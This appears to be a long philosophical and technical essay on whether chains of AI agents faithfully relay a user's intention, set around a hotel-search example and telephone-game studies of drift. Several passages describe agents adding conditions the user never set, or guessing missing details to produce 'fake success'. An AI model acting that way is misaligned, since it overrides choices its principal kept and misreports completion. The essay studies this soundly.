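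Even if attributing a purpose to a chain of machines predicts its behavior well, the chain relays a person's intention only if it got that purpose from her. Testing this would require changing her request and seeing whether the purpose that best fits the chain changes with it.

### Is human thought derived in the same sense?

In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply to a companion essay by Dennett. They find four claims in the essay: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. The second and third claims conflict, since people cannot have *only* the derived kind if it does not differ from the original kind. A sympathetic reader can take Dennett to grant the distinction at first in order to show that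 it collapses. Adams and Aizawa argue that he establishes none of the four claims for the contents of thoughts.

Adams thinks that Dennett confuses two ways in which content can derive from something. He makes this point in a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind. Content derives *causally* from whatever process brought it about. It derives *semantically* only if a mind that already has content imposes a meaning on a symbol. Evolution produced human brains, so their content derives from it causally, but not semantically, because evolution never meant anything. Adams and Aizawa allow that some innate ideas may come from our genes, but genes don't use those ideas to represent anything. The first mind on Earth must therefore have had content that no other mind gave it.

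The post also quotes Haugeland's argument that derived intentionality must come from something original, just as a photocopied image must. Dennett can answer that this chain of derivation ends with natural selection. But one commenter quotes a footnote in which Haugeland counts intentionality as derivative only if it comes from the intentionality of something else "with the same content". Nothing in natural selection has the content that there is a horse outside the window, so by this definition a person's thought about the horse is original even if Dennett's whole evolutionary story is true.

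This seems to me to defeat Dennett's use of the word "derived", though not his claim that nothing beyond interpretation fixes what people mean.

He could drop the word and still hold that the meaning of a human thought depends on history and use, and is sometimes unsettled. To answer that, Adams and Aizawa need an account of what fixes content. Adams points to causal theories such as Dretske's and Fodor's, on which a symbol gets its content from its connections with the things it stands for. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, objects that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of their own. He adds that, by their own admission, derived and underived representations differ only in how they get their content.

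In a chain, an addition can derive from the user causally but not semantically, in Adams's senses. The assistant would have written nothing without her request, but she never meant the "with breakfast" it added.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, objects to the step from the robot to people on different grounds. He argues that natural selection does not explain what our minds are for in the way that a designer explains what a machine is for. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others of its type, to open them. On the selection account, a heart is for pumping blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping blood and this organ is also a heart. The account therefore needs a way to classify the organ as a heart. Shape does not provide one, since fish and mammals have very different hearts and a malformed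 heart is still a heart. Shared ancestry is not enough either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestry but are not organs of the same type. One could define hearts as the organs whose function is to pump blood, but this assumes the function that selection was supposed to explain.

If this argument works, it counts against Dennett's account and every other account that explains the functions of organs by their evolutionary history. Nanay stresses that it does not show that computers cannot think. It also does not change the sleeper's prospects, because a robot can protect someone for four centuries whether or not its builder's mind has the same sort of origin as its own.

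### Can a machine acquire meaning by learning?

Dretske agreed with Searle that existing computers have only derived intentionality, but he allowed that future ones might have more. A doorbell's ring is supposed to indicate that someone is at the door only because people installed it for that purpose. Dretske wanted to find states whose function does not depend on anyone's purposes, and he thought learning could produce them. An organism that repeatedly encounters something in its surroundings can develop an internal state whose function is to indicate that thing. In a letter to Dennett, Dretske accepted that a machine could in principle acquire original intentionality in this way, though it would not have it when first built. The survival robot might have it after days or years of service.

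Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong, and nothing seems to mark where that line falls. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning, natural selection should be able to do the same for a whole species through trial and error. He thought that neither process would fix a single precise meaning for all time.

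Language models have something like a whistle to end learning, since developers usually stop training a model before they release it. Dretske's other condition is harder to assess. Developers choose the training text and decide which answers to reward, so the resulting functions look assigned. But somebody built the survival robot to learn, and Dretske did not think this disqualified it.

If Dretske is right that a system can acquire meanings of its own through learning, it is not clear that this helps a user relay her intention. Suppose a search agent has learned for itself what counts as quiet, and its state indicates that few reviews mention noise. It would then count a new hotel with no reviews as quiet, even one beside a railway line. The agent would be a further source of meaning in the chain, and somebody would have to check its meaning against hers. The same is true of her brother,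 who may sleep through noise that would wake her.

### Is there still an intention to relay?

Searle thought Dennett treated people and machines alike only by denying minds altogether. In his reply to the 1982 letter, he wrote that for Dennett nothing "literally has any intrinsic intentional mental states", and that saying someone has a belief is only adopting a stance towards her. Dennett quoted the charge in his essay and did not deny it.

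Dennett and Searle disagreed about what a brain does besides control a body. Dennett reported that Searle had granted, in conversation, that a computer could in principle control a human body exactly as a brain does. Dennett asked what further power a brain could have if that power never showed in anything the person did or said. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on quite different principles, and that a machine made of beer cans might likewise behave exactly like a person without having any mental states. He thought it absurd to conclude, as Dennett's view required, that the beer cans must feel thirsty or prefer Proust to Balzac.

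A passenger who only wants to reach the next town does not care which locomotive pulls the train, and to that extent the comparison supports the idea that a mindless chain could relay an intention. But engines fail under different conditions, a steam engine when it runs out of water and an electric one when the line loses power. Similarly, a purpose that predicts a chain's behavior on ordinary requests might fail to predict it on a strange one, for reasons that would never affect a human messenger. That would count against the interpretation by Dennett's own standard.

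Searle's charge also applies to the user. If nobody literally has intentions, she has none for a chain to relay. Dennett answers that we may call our intentionality real so long as we recognise where it comes from. On his view, the user's intention shows in what she does and would do. For example, she would turn down a hotel across town, and she would set off at 3 a.m. if the clinic called. The chain then relays her intention if what it brings about fits the best interpretation of her.

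If human intentionality is derived too, a person who instructs an agent is no longer the final authority on what she meant. Suppose she asks for a hotel within ten minutes of a clinic, the agent finds one ten minutes from the gate but fifteen from the entrance, and she protests that she meant the entrance. For Searle, what she meant is a fact about her mind. For Dennett, her protest is good evidence of what she meant, and so is what she would have said if the agent had asked her beforehand. But if her answer would have depended on how the agent phrased the question, then on his view there was no fact about which one she meant, so the agent could not have got it wrong.

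### The distinction applied to language models

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, sides broadly with Dennett. On Choi's definition, a system knows a subject such as multiplication if one fixed, finite procedure lets it answer an endless range of new questions, whereas a lookup table has to grow with every answer. Choi identifies intentionality with the existence of such a procedure, and so rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both machines and brains. Choi offers this as a rival to Searle's framing, not as a refutation, and sets aside how a system acquired its procedure, which is a large exclusion because "derived" is a claim about where meaning comes from. Choi also limits the account to tasks for which someone can specify or judge what counts as correct. In the hotel search, the account therefore covers prices and walking times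 more easily than a purpose the user never stated.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) defends the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, because the thought means something to her. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty rather than mistaken, and its reading is about temperature only because people take it that way. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer because they learn to predict the next token and sample from the likely ones without weighing reasons. Keshet replies to Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help to predict it, but does not make those beliefs mean anything to the system.

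Dennett would say the same of the person with the dog, and Keshet does not discuss Dennett's argument from evolution. Keshet also writes that models do not sample during training, but developers now commonly train agents by reinforcement learning too, in which a model samples its own attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This is closer to the learning Dretske had in mind than predicting text is, though it does not show that a model's states mean anything to the model.

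Theories that more readily grant meaning to models' words leave the same gap. Grindrod takes one of his two theories of how those words can have meaning from Millikan, whom Dennett counts as an ally. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that her theory applies to models' words, but points out that it is neutral on whether a model does anything intentionally. By Millikan's standard, a search agent's message could therefore be about St Anne's even if the agent had no intention of finding a hotel there.

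## When a model divides a task or fills a gap, is the result still what the user intended?

Suppose the assistant divides the hotel search between two subagents. It tells one to list the hotels under £150 a night within ten minutes' walk of St Anne's, and the other to search guests' reviews of every hotel in town for complaints about noise. The user asked for one hotel and never mentioned lists or reviews. But if the assistant then picks a hotel that is on the list and has no noise complaints, it has done what she asked. An instruction can therefore serve a request without having the same content.

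### Saying the same thing

In *On Saying That* (1968), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how a sentence such as "Galileo said that the earth moves" works. Galileo's words were "Eppur si muove", so the report contains none of them. On Davidson's analysis, the reporter in effect makes two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves". The word "that" points to the second utterance, and the report is true if the second utterance matches something Galileo uttered. To match, the reporter's words must be "the same in import here and now as his then and there". Davidson calls two speakers whose utterances match in this way *samesayers*.

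Orders fit this form too, since Davidson counts "He commanded that" among the phrases that introduce an utterance in this way. The assistant could write "She asked for a quiet hotel under £150 near St Anne's" and be the user's samesayer, if a model can say anything, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny.

Samesaying is a fairly loose standard. Davidson imagines a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator. A word-for-word report seems safe until the man adds that it is roundish and wrinkled and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. By "hippopotamus" he apparently means what other people mean by "orange". Davidson follows the philosopher W. V. Quine in holding that there is often no fact to decide between reports that differ in meaning, because nobody can fully separate what a speaker means by his words from what he believes. So an agent that writes "peaceful" for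 "quiet" may report the user as accurately as one that copies the word.

In *What Galileo Said*, Biro (2021) objects that Davidson's two-utterance form cannot accommodate tense, which interferes with samesaying. Whether or not the objection succeeds, time matters in practice. If the user types "a room for tomorrow" at 11.50 p.m. and a subagent reads it at 12.10 a.m., "tomorrow" refers to a different day.

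Divided tasks fail the samesaying test, however loosely it is applied. "She asked for a list of noise complaints" is a false report of what she said. If every instruction in a chain had to mean the same as what the user said, the assistant could never give another agent part of the work. Samesaying is a good test for the boy who recites the farmer's offer, but a poor one for anyone who has to work out how to get something done.

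### Plans with parts missing

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention suits divided tasks better. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he treats intentions for the future as elements of plans and stresses that these plans are usually partial. In one example, he intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. He must solve this problem in time, or his plan will fail for lack of means. His plans also rule out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he means to see an old friend then. He can still take a taxi or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost.

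When a traveler who intends to catch a flight chooses to take a taxi, he adds to his plan. The addition does not corrupt his original intention, because intending to catch the flight commits him to settling such things eventually. Davidson's standard is whether a later utterance matches an earlier one, whereas on Bratman's account the later plan is expected to contain more than the earlier one.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns the account into a design for an artificial agent. The paper calls a plan structurally partial when it settles an end and leaves the means for later. Someone may decide to buy a book without deciding which route to take to the shop, or whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. In the design, a "compatibility filter" discards options that clash with the agent's existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about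 the rest. Bratman, Israel and Pollack note that a filter may be "leaky" and let through options that clash, or "clogged" and block options that don't.

Their agent fills gaps in its own plans, so it already holds all the plans that must constrain the choice. Delegation separates those plans. Somebody who knew only about the Sunday flight would see nothing wrong with booking the afternoon limousine. Similarly, a search agent may choose a hotel whose latest check-in is 8 p.m., although the assistant knows that the user's train arrives at nine.

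### Comparing outcomes

One can compare the outcomes that two instructions allow even when their contents differ. Let *A* be the set of outcomes that satisfy the user, and *B* the set of outcomes that satisfy the instructions another agent receives. The hand-over is safe when *B* is not empty and *B* ⊆ *A*, which means that every way of carrying out the new instructions would also satisfy the user. *B* must not be empty because the empty set is a subset of every set, so an impossible instruction such as "a hotel under £150 that charges at least £200" would otherwise count as safe.

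In a hypothetical town with 40 hotels, 8 would satisfy the user. The assistant hands the search to an agent that picks arbitrarily among the hotels that fit its instructions.

| Instruction passed on | Hotels admitted | Of these, hotels that satisfy her | Chance of a satisfactory choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All her conditions, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Drops "quiet" | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Replaces "quiet" with "four stars" | 10 | 5 | 50% |
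| Adds "from her usual chain" | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Dropping "quiet" makes the instruction a leaky filter, which lets in twelve unsuitable hotels but excludes no good ones. Requiring four stars makes it both leaky and clogged, because it lets in five unsuitable hotels and excludes three good ones. In either case, the search agent may return the wrong hotel after doing exactly what the assistant told it to do. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes an agent that correctly answers the question it received but gets the user's own question wrong.

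These chances apply when the chain makes the booking without consulting her again. If the search agent instead brings back three different hotels, picked at random from the 20, and she can tell which are quiet, the chance that at least one suits her is about 81 per cent (1 − 220/1,140). A person who makes the final choice can therefore still get what she intended after giving a careless instruction.

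A series of safe hand-overs is safe as a whole, even if the last agent never sees the original request. If the search agent writes instructions for a listings agent, and every outcome that satisfies those instructions also satisfies the search agent's own, then every such outcome is also in *A*. But each hand-over may leave fewer outcomes that satisfy the instructions. If the assistant asks for her usual chain, four hotels remain. If the search agent adds breakfast, perhaps one remains, and if the listings agent then requires a car park, there may be none.

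When the assistant splits a task, it has to apply the test to the combined result. Suppose the user will pay at most £200 in total for one night's room and a train ticket. If the assistant gives each of two subagents a £200 limit, one may return a £150 room and the other a £90 ticket. Both are within the limit, but together they come to £240. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives groups of agents tasks with this structure, where every requirement under test depends on the combined work of two agents.

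The assistant could make the split safe by allowing £130 for the room and £70 for the ticket. But this would rule out a £150 room with a £40 ticket, which she would have been happy with, and add two limits she never mentioned. Such additions are hard to avoid if the subagents can't consult each other.

The condition about her usual hotel chain is different because the search could easily have gone ahead without it. It earns the same perfect score as her own words, but it adds an aim she did not state, which is to keep her business with one company. Nobody would notice while the four hotels that meet the condition have rooms. If they fill up, the search agent will report that it found nothing, although four other hotels that would satisfy her may be free. A chain of agents can therefore produce the right outcome and still add an aim. It can also pass the test by luck, like the listings agent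 that returns the same hotel whatever anyone asks for.

To apply the test, someone also has to decide what belongs in *A*, which is harder than deciding what belongs in *B*. The eight hotels have to meet the conditions she typed and serve what she wants a hotel for. If only the typed conditions counted, there might be nine, including the hotel that locks its door at ten.

### When does an addition belong to her intention?

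One plausible rule is that a model's addition belongs to the user's intention if she left that choice open. This works for Bratman's payment card example. If she tells the assistant to buy a book and does not care which card it uses, its choice of card completes her plan.

People leave details out of their requests for different reasons. Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, give the example "Locate the best yoga class in my city", which doesn't specify the city or what counts as best. They rank the missing city as the more important detail, because the agent can't search without it. But the user knows which city she lives in and forgot to mention it, so she hasn't left that choice to the agent. If the agent picks a city for her, it may produce what they call "fake success", a task that seems complete but is far from what she wanted. They trained a model to ask for such details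 before it passes a task on.

Even when a user has left something open, an agent can infer more freedom than she gave it. Suppose she wants to sleep near a clinic and doesn't mind whether her hotel serves breakfast. The search agent may return a hotel that does, but it doesn't follow that it may exclude every hotel that doesn't. Bratman's account explains the difference, since a partial plan leaves open the *means* to an end, and a breakfast requirement isn't a means to sleeping near the clinic.

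Another rule is that an addition is hers if she would accept it when the assistant showed it to her. Software can apply this rule by asking her, but her answer depends on what the assistant shows her. If it shows her one of the four hotels in her usual chain, she will accept it, because all four satisfy her. If it shows her the condition and the four hotels the condition excluded, she may notice one that is cheaper and closer, and reject the condition.

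She may also accept things she had not intended. If the assistant offers to book a massage at the hotel, she may say yes, though she had no such plan a minute earlier. The farmer who ratifies his sister's £950 contract is bound by it from then on, but that doesn't show that he meant to pay £950 when he sent her. It also matters who accepts. Ferreira (2026) notes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that in a chain of agents, the one that assigns a subtask may not be the ultimate *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act. If the search agent tells the assistant about its breakfast condition and the assistant agrees, the user has not accepted it.

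A third rule counts an addition as hers if it serves her purpose. This explains why a preference for side streets seems faithful when she has asked for quiet, and why the £130 limit seems faithful when she has set a total budget. But the rule alone permits too much. It would allow a £190 room opposite the clinic, which would get her to her father faster than anything under £150, even though she has already decided what she will pay. On Bratman's account, what a person has settled limits the options she considers, even if an excluded option is attractive. The agent may also guess her purpose wrongly, as with the clinic's guest room.

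People can make these judgements easier by saying more at the start. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person who delegates state their purposes, which purpose has priority when they conflict, what the agent may and may not do, and the values it should apply when the rules don't settle a case. If the user had written that reaching her father quickly mattered more than the price, the assistant would have had a good reason to tell her about the £190 room.

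None of the three rules is enough alone, but parts of them can be combined. An added condition plausibly belongs to her intention if it is a means to something she has settled, she left the choice of means open, and it conflicts with nothing else she has settled. If she accepts the condition knowing which options it excludes, that is good evidence that it meets these requirements. The condition about side streets meets them. The one about her usual chain does not, unless it is a means to something she wants, for instance because she knows that its hotels let guests in at any hour.

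These rules let an assistant use its memory of where she likes to stay, as long as it doesn't turn that memory into a requirement. If it writes "prefer her usual chain, but consider any hotel that meets her conditions", all eight hotels remain available, and the search still works when the chain is full. A breakfast requirement that eliminates the one quiet hotel beside the clinic fails all three rules. Whose condition it is is a separate question.

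### Passing on the whole task or a part

Since additions are hard to judge, the assistant could pass on the whole request. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *full delegation*, in which the first agent forwards the task unchanged, from *partial delegation*, in which it forwards a transformed version after splitting the task, leaving out context or rephrasing it. In the paper's set-up, the second agent sees only the forwarded text, not the original task or the first agent's reasoning. The paper is about harmful tasks, but the distinction is general. Its notation treats the forwarded part as a subset of the original task, but that doesn't make the forwarded part safer, because an instruction with fewer conditions usually allows more outcomes.

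The system in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) uses agents to improve computer programs. Its orchestrator must pass on the task description exactly as the user submitted it. The orchestrator fills in fixed templates and does not change the content of the task, so it has no opportunity to add a condition of its own.

A subagent can still misread the user's exact words, as with the unnamed clinic. Davidson could tell that the man's "hippopotamus" was an orange only because the man went on talking. Similarly, if the user told the assistant earlier that by "quiet" she means a place where nobody will try to chat with her, a subagent that receives only her exact request may look for a place with thick walls. Forwarding the full request also doesn't divide the work, so two subagents that receive it may both do the whole search.

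One compromise is to send a subagent both its subtask and the original question, as the standard message in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) does. The subagent should concentrate on the subtask, address the whole question only when necessary, and request a revision if changing the task would help. A listings agent with both texts could see that "with breakfast" appears in its subtask but not in the user's request. It would then have to decide which text to follow, and since it was told to concentrate on the subtask, it may well exclude the hotels without breakfast.

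Sending everything also reveals private information that the listings agent doesn't need, such as the fact that someone is having an operation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue more generally in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that tasks which need a lot of context expose more private information and are harder to give to agents one doesn't fully trust.

### What should go with a task

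Tomašev and colleagues argue that a delegating agent should do more than divide up a task. It should also make its intent clear, define roles and boundaries, settle who has authority and responsibility, agree on how to check the result, and say exactly how much freedom it grants. They distinguish *atomic execution*, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from *open-ended delegation*, in which it may set its own subgoals. Stating how much freedom is granted would help with the first of the three rules, because the search agent would know which choices the assistant had left to it, but the assistant can't give away a choice that the user kept for herself.

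Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a subtask only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective to verify, the agent should keep dividing the task until every part can be checked. This suits the price limit and the walking time, but an assistant that needs a checkable condition may replace "quiet" with "four stars", which is easy to verify. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what she values and give feedback along the way, so they would presumably send "quiet" back to the user. They also worry about long chains in which each agent accepts any request that breaks no rule and becomes an "unthinking router" for small misunderstandings. They want agents to stop and query a request that is permitted but ambiguous.

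Other proposals focus on keeping a record of what the user intended. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes an *intent* as a record with fields for the goal, constraints, authority, policies, context, success criteria and timing. Agents may not overwrite the original, so the system stores any reinterpretation as a new version. If the intent is ambiguous, the system can ask the user, use a cautious default or refer the matter to a person for review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that every hand-over preserve the chain from the person to the agent that finally acts, and that software turn a request into an object that people can review. It leaves open how to detect ambiguity while converting the request, and how to mark decisions that nobody may delegate.

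Several designers also propose narrowing each agent's permissions at every step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only has to summarise documents, which should not inherit the right to change them. The survey calls this a shared intuition among a few early sources and reports that nobody has settled how to describe a task's scope precisely enough for machines and clearly enough for users. Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't keep its aim in line with the user's. For example, a listings agent that can only read web pages can't book a hotel, but it can still leave out the one the user would have wanted.

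Chen and colleagues tested a more exact method. The orchestrator quotes each requirement word for word from the user's request and adds a condition that a program can check. Ordinary code then discards any item whose quotation does not occur in the request, signs the list so that any alteration can be detected, and compares the final decision with every item. The code would discard "with breakfast" because the assistant could not quote any words from the request to support it.

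The method depends on the orchestrator picking out the right requirements. In runs with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the code caught 78.7 per cent of the decisions that broke a requirement, against 59.0 per cent for a language model doing the same check. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of requirements, the code caught every such decision, so the remaining errors came from mistakes in the orchestrator's lists. The requests also included a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule, and an orchestrator could quote such a draft accurately and still misrepresent what the user wanted. The tasks were artificial, with whole-number settings, and a word such as "quiet" would again need a definition first.

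In *ScopeAct* (2026), a system for operating mobile phones, one agent turns the user's instruction into a series of subgoals and another chooses the actions. When the subgoals run out, the first agent compares the state of the phone with the original instruction and delegates further subgoals if something is missing. A check like this could catch the hotel beside the railway line, because the original request still contains the word "quiet". It would not flag a hotel from her usual chain, since all four of those satisfy her. To discover that the search was limited to that chain, someone would have to compare the instructions themselves, or ask why the search never considered the other four hotels.

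## How much of an instruction survives a chain of models?

Researchers can measure how much of a text gets through a chain of models. Most adapt the children's game of telephone. They give a text to one model, pass its version to another, and after several rounds compare the latest version with the original.

### Twelve facts through six links

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, came closest to testing how agents hand over work. A program wrote short briefs about software migrations, technical incidents and deliveries, each containing twelve invented facts, such as a ticket's owner, the number of days remaining, the budget or a prohibited action. Each of six links received only the previous link's message and had to write out the complete hand-over again. After each link, a strong model read the latest message and answered twelve questions about the facts, and the program compared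 its answers with the original facts.

The links wrote in one of five formats. Two were prose, either free or with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes exactly as they were. The other three were a JSON form with six fixed fields, three-part statements such as "Okafor, owns, ticket", and a list of labelled values.

With DeepSeek-v4-flash, the stronger of the two models Zeng compared, the messages still yielded at least 97.3 per cent of the right answers in every format after six links, and 100 per cent in prose with the precision instruction. Most of the loss occurred when the model first turned the brief into the format. The labelled values lost 2.7 points at that step and nothing noticeable afterwards. Zeng also had each link explain which item was most urgent before passing the brief on. This made the messages 24 to 53 per cent longer but changed accuracy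 by less than two points.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home graphics card, did much worse. After six links its messages yielded between 61 and 82 per cent of the right answers, depending on the format. Zeng also counted the facts whose wording was still in the message, which requires no model as a judge:

| Format (small model) | Facts still worded correctly after 1 link | After 6 links |
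|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 95% | 82% |
| Free prose | 87% | 71% |
| Form with fixed fields | 84% | 80% |
| Three-part statements | 83% | 65% |
| Labelled values | 73% | 59% |

With the form, the small model lost a good deal at the start, when it had to sort a paragraph into fields, but little after that. Zeng attributes this to each fact having a fixed place, which lets the next model put it in the right field. This supports engineers who want a typed contract between agents. But a form has fields only for what its designer foresaw, and a form for hotel searches may have none for a father's operation.

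Zeng attributes the difference between the models to capability, but they also differ in maker and in how they were run, and two models are too few to show where the change happens. Still, the result counts against the idea that models inevitably garble what they pass on, because a good current model can hand over everything six times in a row when that is its task.

### An error made early

In another test with the small model, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible in the third link's message with one that was not in the brief, for example changing "Felix Okafor" to "Hassan Petrov". Zeng then ran the rest of each chain twice, once with the wrong name and once with the right one, so that any later difference came from the swap.

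The wrong name was still there three links later in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, and the right name in 86 to 100 per cent. A good channel is "faithful, not corrective" in the sense that it preserves a mistake as reliably as a fact. If the search agent adds "with breakfast" to the user's request, a good channel will pass that addition on as reliably as her price limit.

No later link could have found Zeng's error from its message alone, because nothing else in the brief implied who the right person was. Some errors make a message contradict itself. If a message allows £150 a night but gives a total of £100 for two nights, an attentive agent might ask about it. Zeng did not test errors of this kind.

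The swap did not detectably harm the other eleven facts. For free prose, however, the test could not rule out a loss of up to 13 points, and no other fact depended on the name. A wrong clinic would probably do more damage, because the walking time and the choice of streets depend on it.

### Where repeated rewriting leads

Earlier experiments gave models more freedom and ran them for longer. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through 50-step chains, using six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3. Each agent had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at each step.

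They were looking for *attractors*, a term from the study of how human culture changes. An attractor is a state towards which texts move wherever they start. To find one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the value *I*/(1 − *s*), and faster when *s* is closer to 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.25. A text of 400 characters becomes 700 characters long, and a text of 2,000 becomes 1,100. A second pass through the chain gives 775 and 875, and further passes bring both close to 800.

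Perez and colleagues found an attractor, a value toward which the text drifted, for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity fell almost to zero within a few steps. Texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The attractors were weakest when models had to rephrase the text, stronger when they took inspiration from it and strongest when they continued it. Results after one step were often a poor guide to results after fifty. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first but more toxic after nine steps.

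The slope *s* helps show whether a text's properties come from the person or the model. By Lederman and Mahowald's test, a property came from an input if the output would have been different had the input been different. When *s* is 1 and *I* is 0, the last text has the same length as the first. When *s* is near 0, the last text would have had much the same length whatever the person wrote, so its length comes from the model and the task. Perez and colleagues measured tone and style, not conditions such as a price limit, but their results suggest that additions might come from a model's habits. A model that habitually recommends breakfast would add it whether or not the user wants it, and a chain of copies of that model would have several chances to do so.

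Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested whether facts, rather than tone, survived repeated translation. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. After each round, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split the text into single claims and checked them against the original.

News articles lost accuracy slowly when Llama repeatedly translated them through French and more than four times as fast through Thai (average gradients of 0.004 and 0.018 on the researchers' scale). Mistral did worse in both languages. One article originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round through Thai, it described a bus being fined $50,000. By the hundredth, it described an explosion and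 a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock.

The number 50,000 stayed the same through the translations, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment, so a check for the number alone would have missed the error. The models were small, however, and 100 rounds amount to 200 translations, far more than the three rewritings that Claude Code allows by default. Mohamed and colleagues also found that stricter prompts and a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, reduced the distortion.

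### The dispute over the rumour chain

Instructions mattered in another early experiment. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models distort rumours as people do. They passed ten stories along a line of 15 agents, running each story ten times. The agents had to paraphrase each story rather than copy it.

Software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning classed 76 per cent of GPT-3.5's versions of the stories as distorted, while human judges put the figure at 46 per cent. For GPT-4, the software found no distorted versions and the human judges found 10 per cent. People tend to shorten a rumour as they pass it on, but both models made the stories longer. Liu and colleagues concluded that agents pass on information more accurately than people do, but still tend to distort it somewhat.

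*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit first released in 2025, disputes what this shows. The auditors reviewed 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour and reran five of them. They found that Liu and colleagues had told the agents in the rumour chain to pass the story on "as accurately as possible". The auditors reran the chain with that instruction, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the original instruction, the story drifted from its source significantly faster. They concluded that the accuracy Liu and colleagues had seen came from the prompt and did not show how agents behave when left to themselves.

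In the rerun, agents with no instruction also did not differ significantly from agents told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079). If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about eight times in a hundred. That is close to the usual threshold of five, so the result does not show that the two groups behaved alike.

The auditors' complaint is fair if the aim is to simulate a society, because people who pass on gossip aren't instructed to be accurate. For someone building a chain of agents, that instruction is part of the design, and the audit is useful because it measures the instruction's effect. Zeng's results support this. The precision instruction gave the best prose at both levels of capability, and it used fewer words than the form. But an agent that has to divide a task can't just follow an instruction to repeat everything.

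### Small losses over many links

Even a reliable chain may lose a little of an instruction at each link, and the losses add up. If each link keeps a given detail with probability 0.95, independently of the other links, the detail survives *n* links with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.86 for three links, 0.77 for five and 0.60 for ten.

A request usually has several details that matter. The hotel has to be quiet, cost under £150, be within ten minutes' walk, and be near the right clinic. If each of these four details independently has a 0.95 chance of surviving each link, all of them survive three links with probability 0.95¹², or 0.54, and ten links with probability 0.13.

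*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this formula to the intent of the person at the start of the chain. It assumes, without measuring, a 3 per cent loss at each step, which gives a loss of about 14.1 per cent after five agents and 26.3 per cent after ten. These figures are the probability that an intention has failed to get through, not the fraction of it that is missing. The 26.3 per cent figure doesn't mean, for example, that a search that has lost the clinic's name keeps about three quarters of what the user wanted.

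Losses at successive links are often not independent, and this can help more of an instruction survive. In Zeng's experiment the small model kept the wording of 84 per cent of the facts when it first filled in the form. The same rate of loss at each of six links would have left 36 per cent, but the measured figure was 80 per cent, because most of the loss happened at that first step.

Some details are also harder to keep than others. Suppose half of them, such as prices and names, always survive, and the other half, such as "quiet", survive each link with probability 0.9. An engineer who tested one link would find an average survival rate of 95 per cent, which would predict that 60 per cent of the details remain after ten links. The actual figure would be 67 per cent, but all the lost details would be of the second kind. A high average can therefore hide the fact that the chain often drops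 a condition that is hard to put into numbers.

The formula also assumes that a lost detail never comes back, but later agents can recover it if they can read the original request. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, explain precisely why access to the source matters. They study systems in which specialists read records and send short reports to a coordinator, which must produce a complete plan.

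Their account splits the coordinator's risk of choosing wrongly into two parts, *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*), where *H* is all the information the coordinator has. *V*(*H*) is the smallest risk achievable with that information, and *e*(*H*) is the extra risk from using it badly. Thinking longer, or having another agent review the plan, can reduce *e*(*H*), but only new information from a better report or another look at the records can reduce *V*(*H*).

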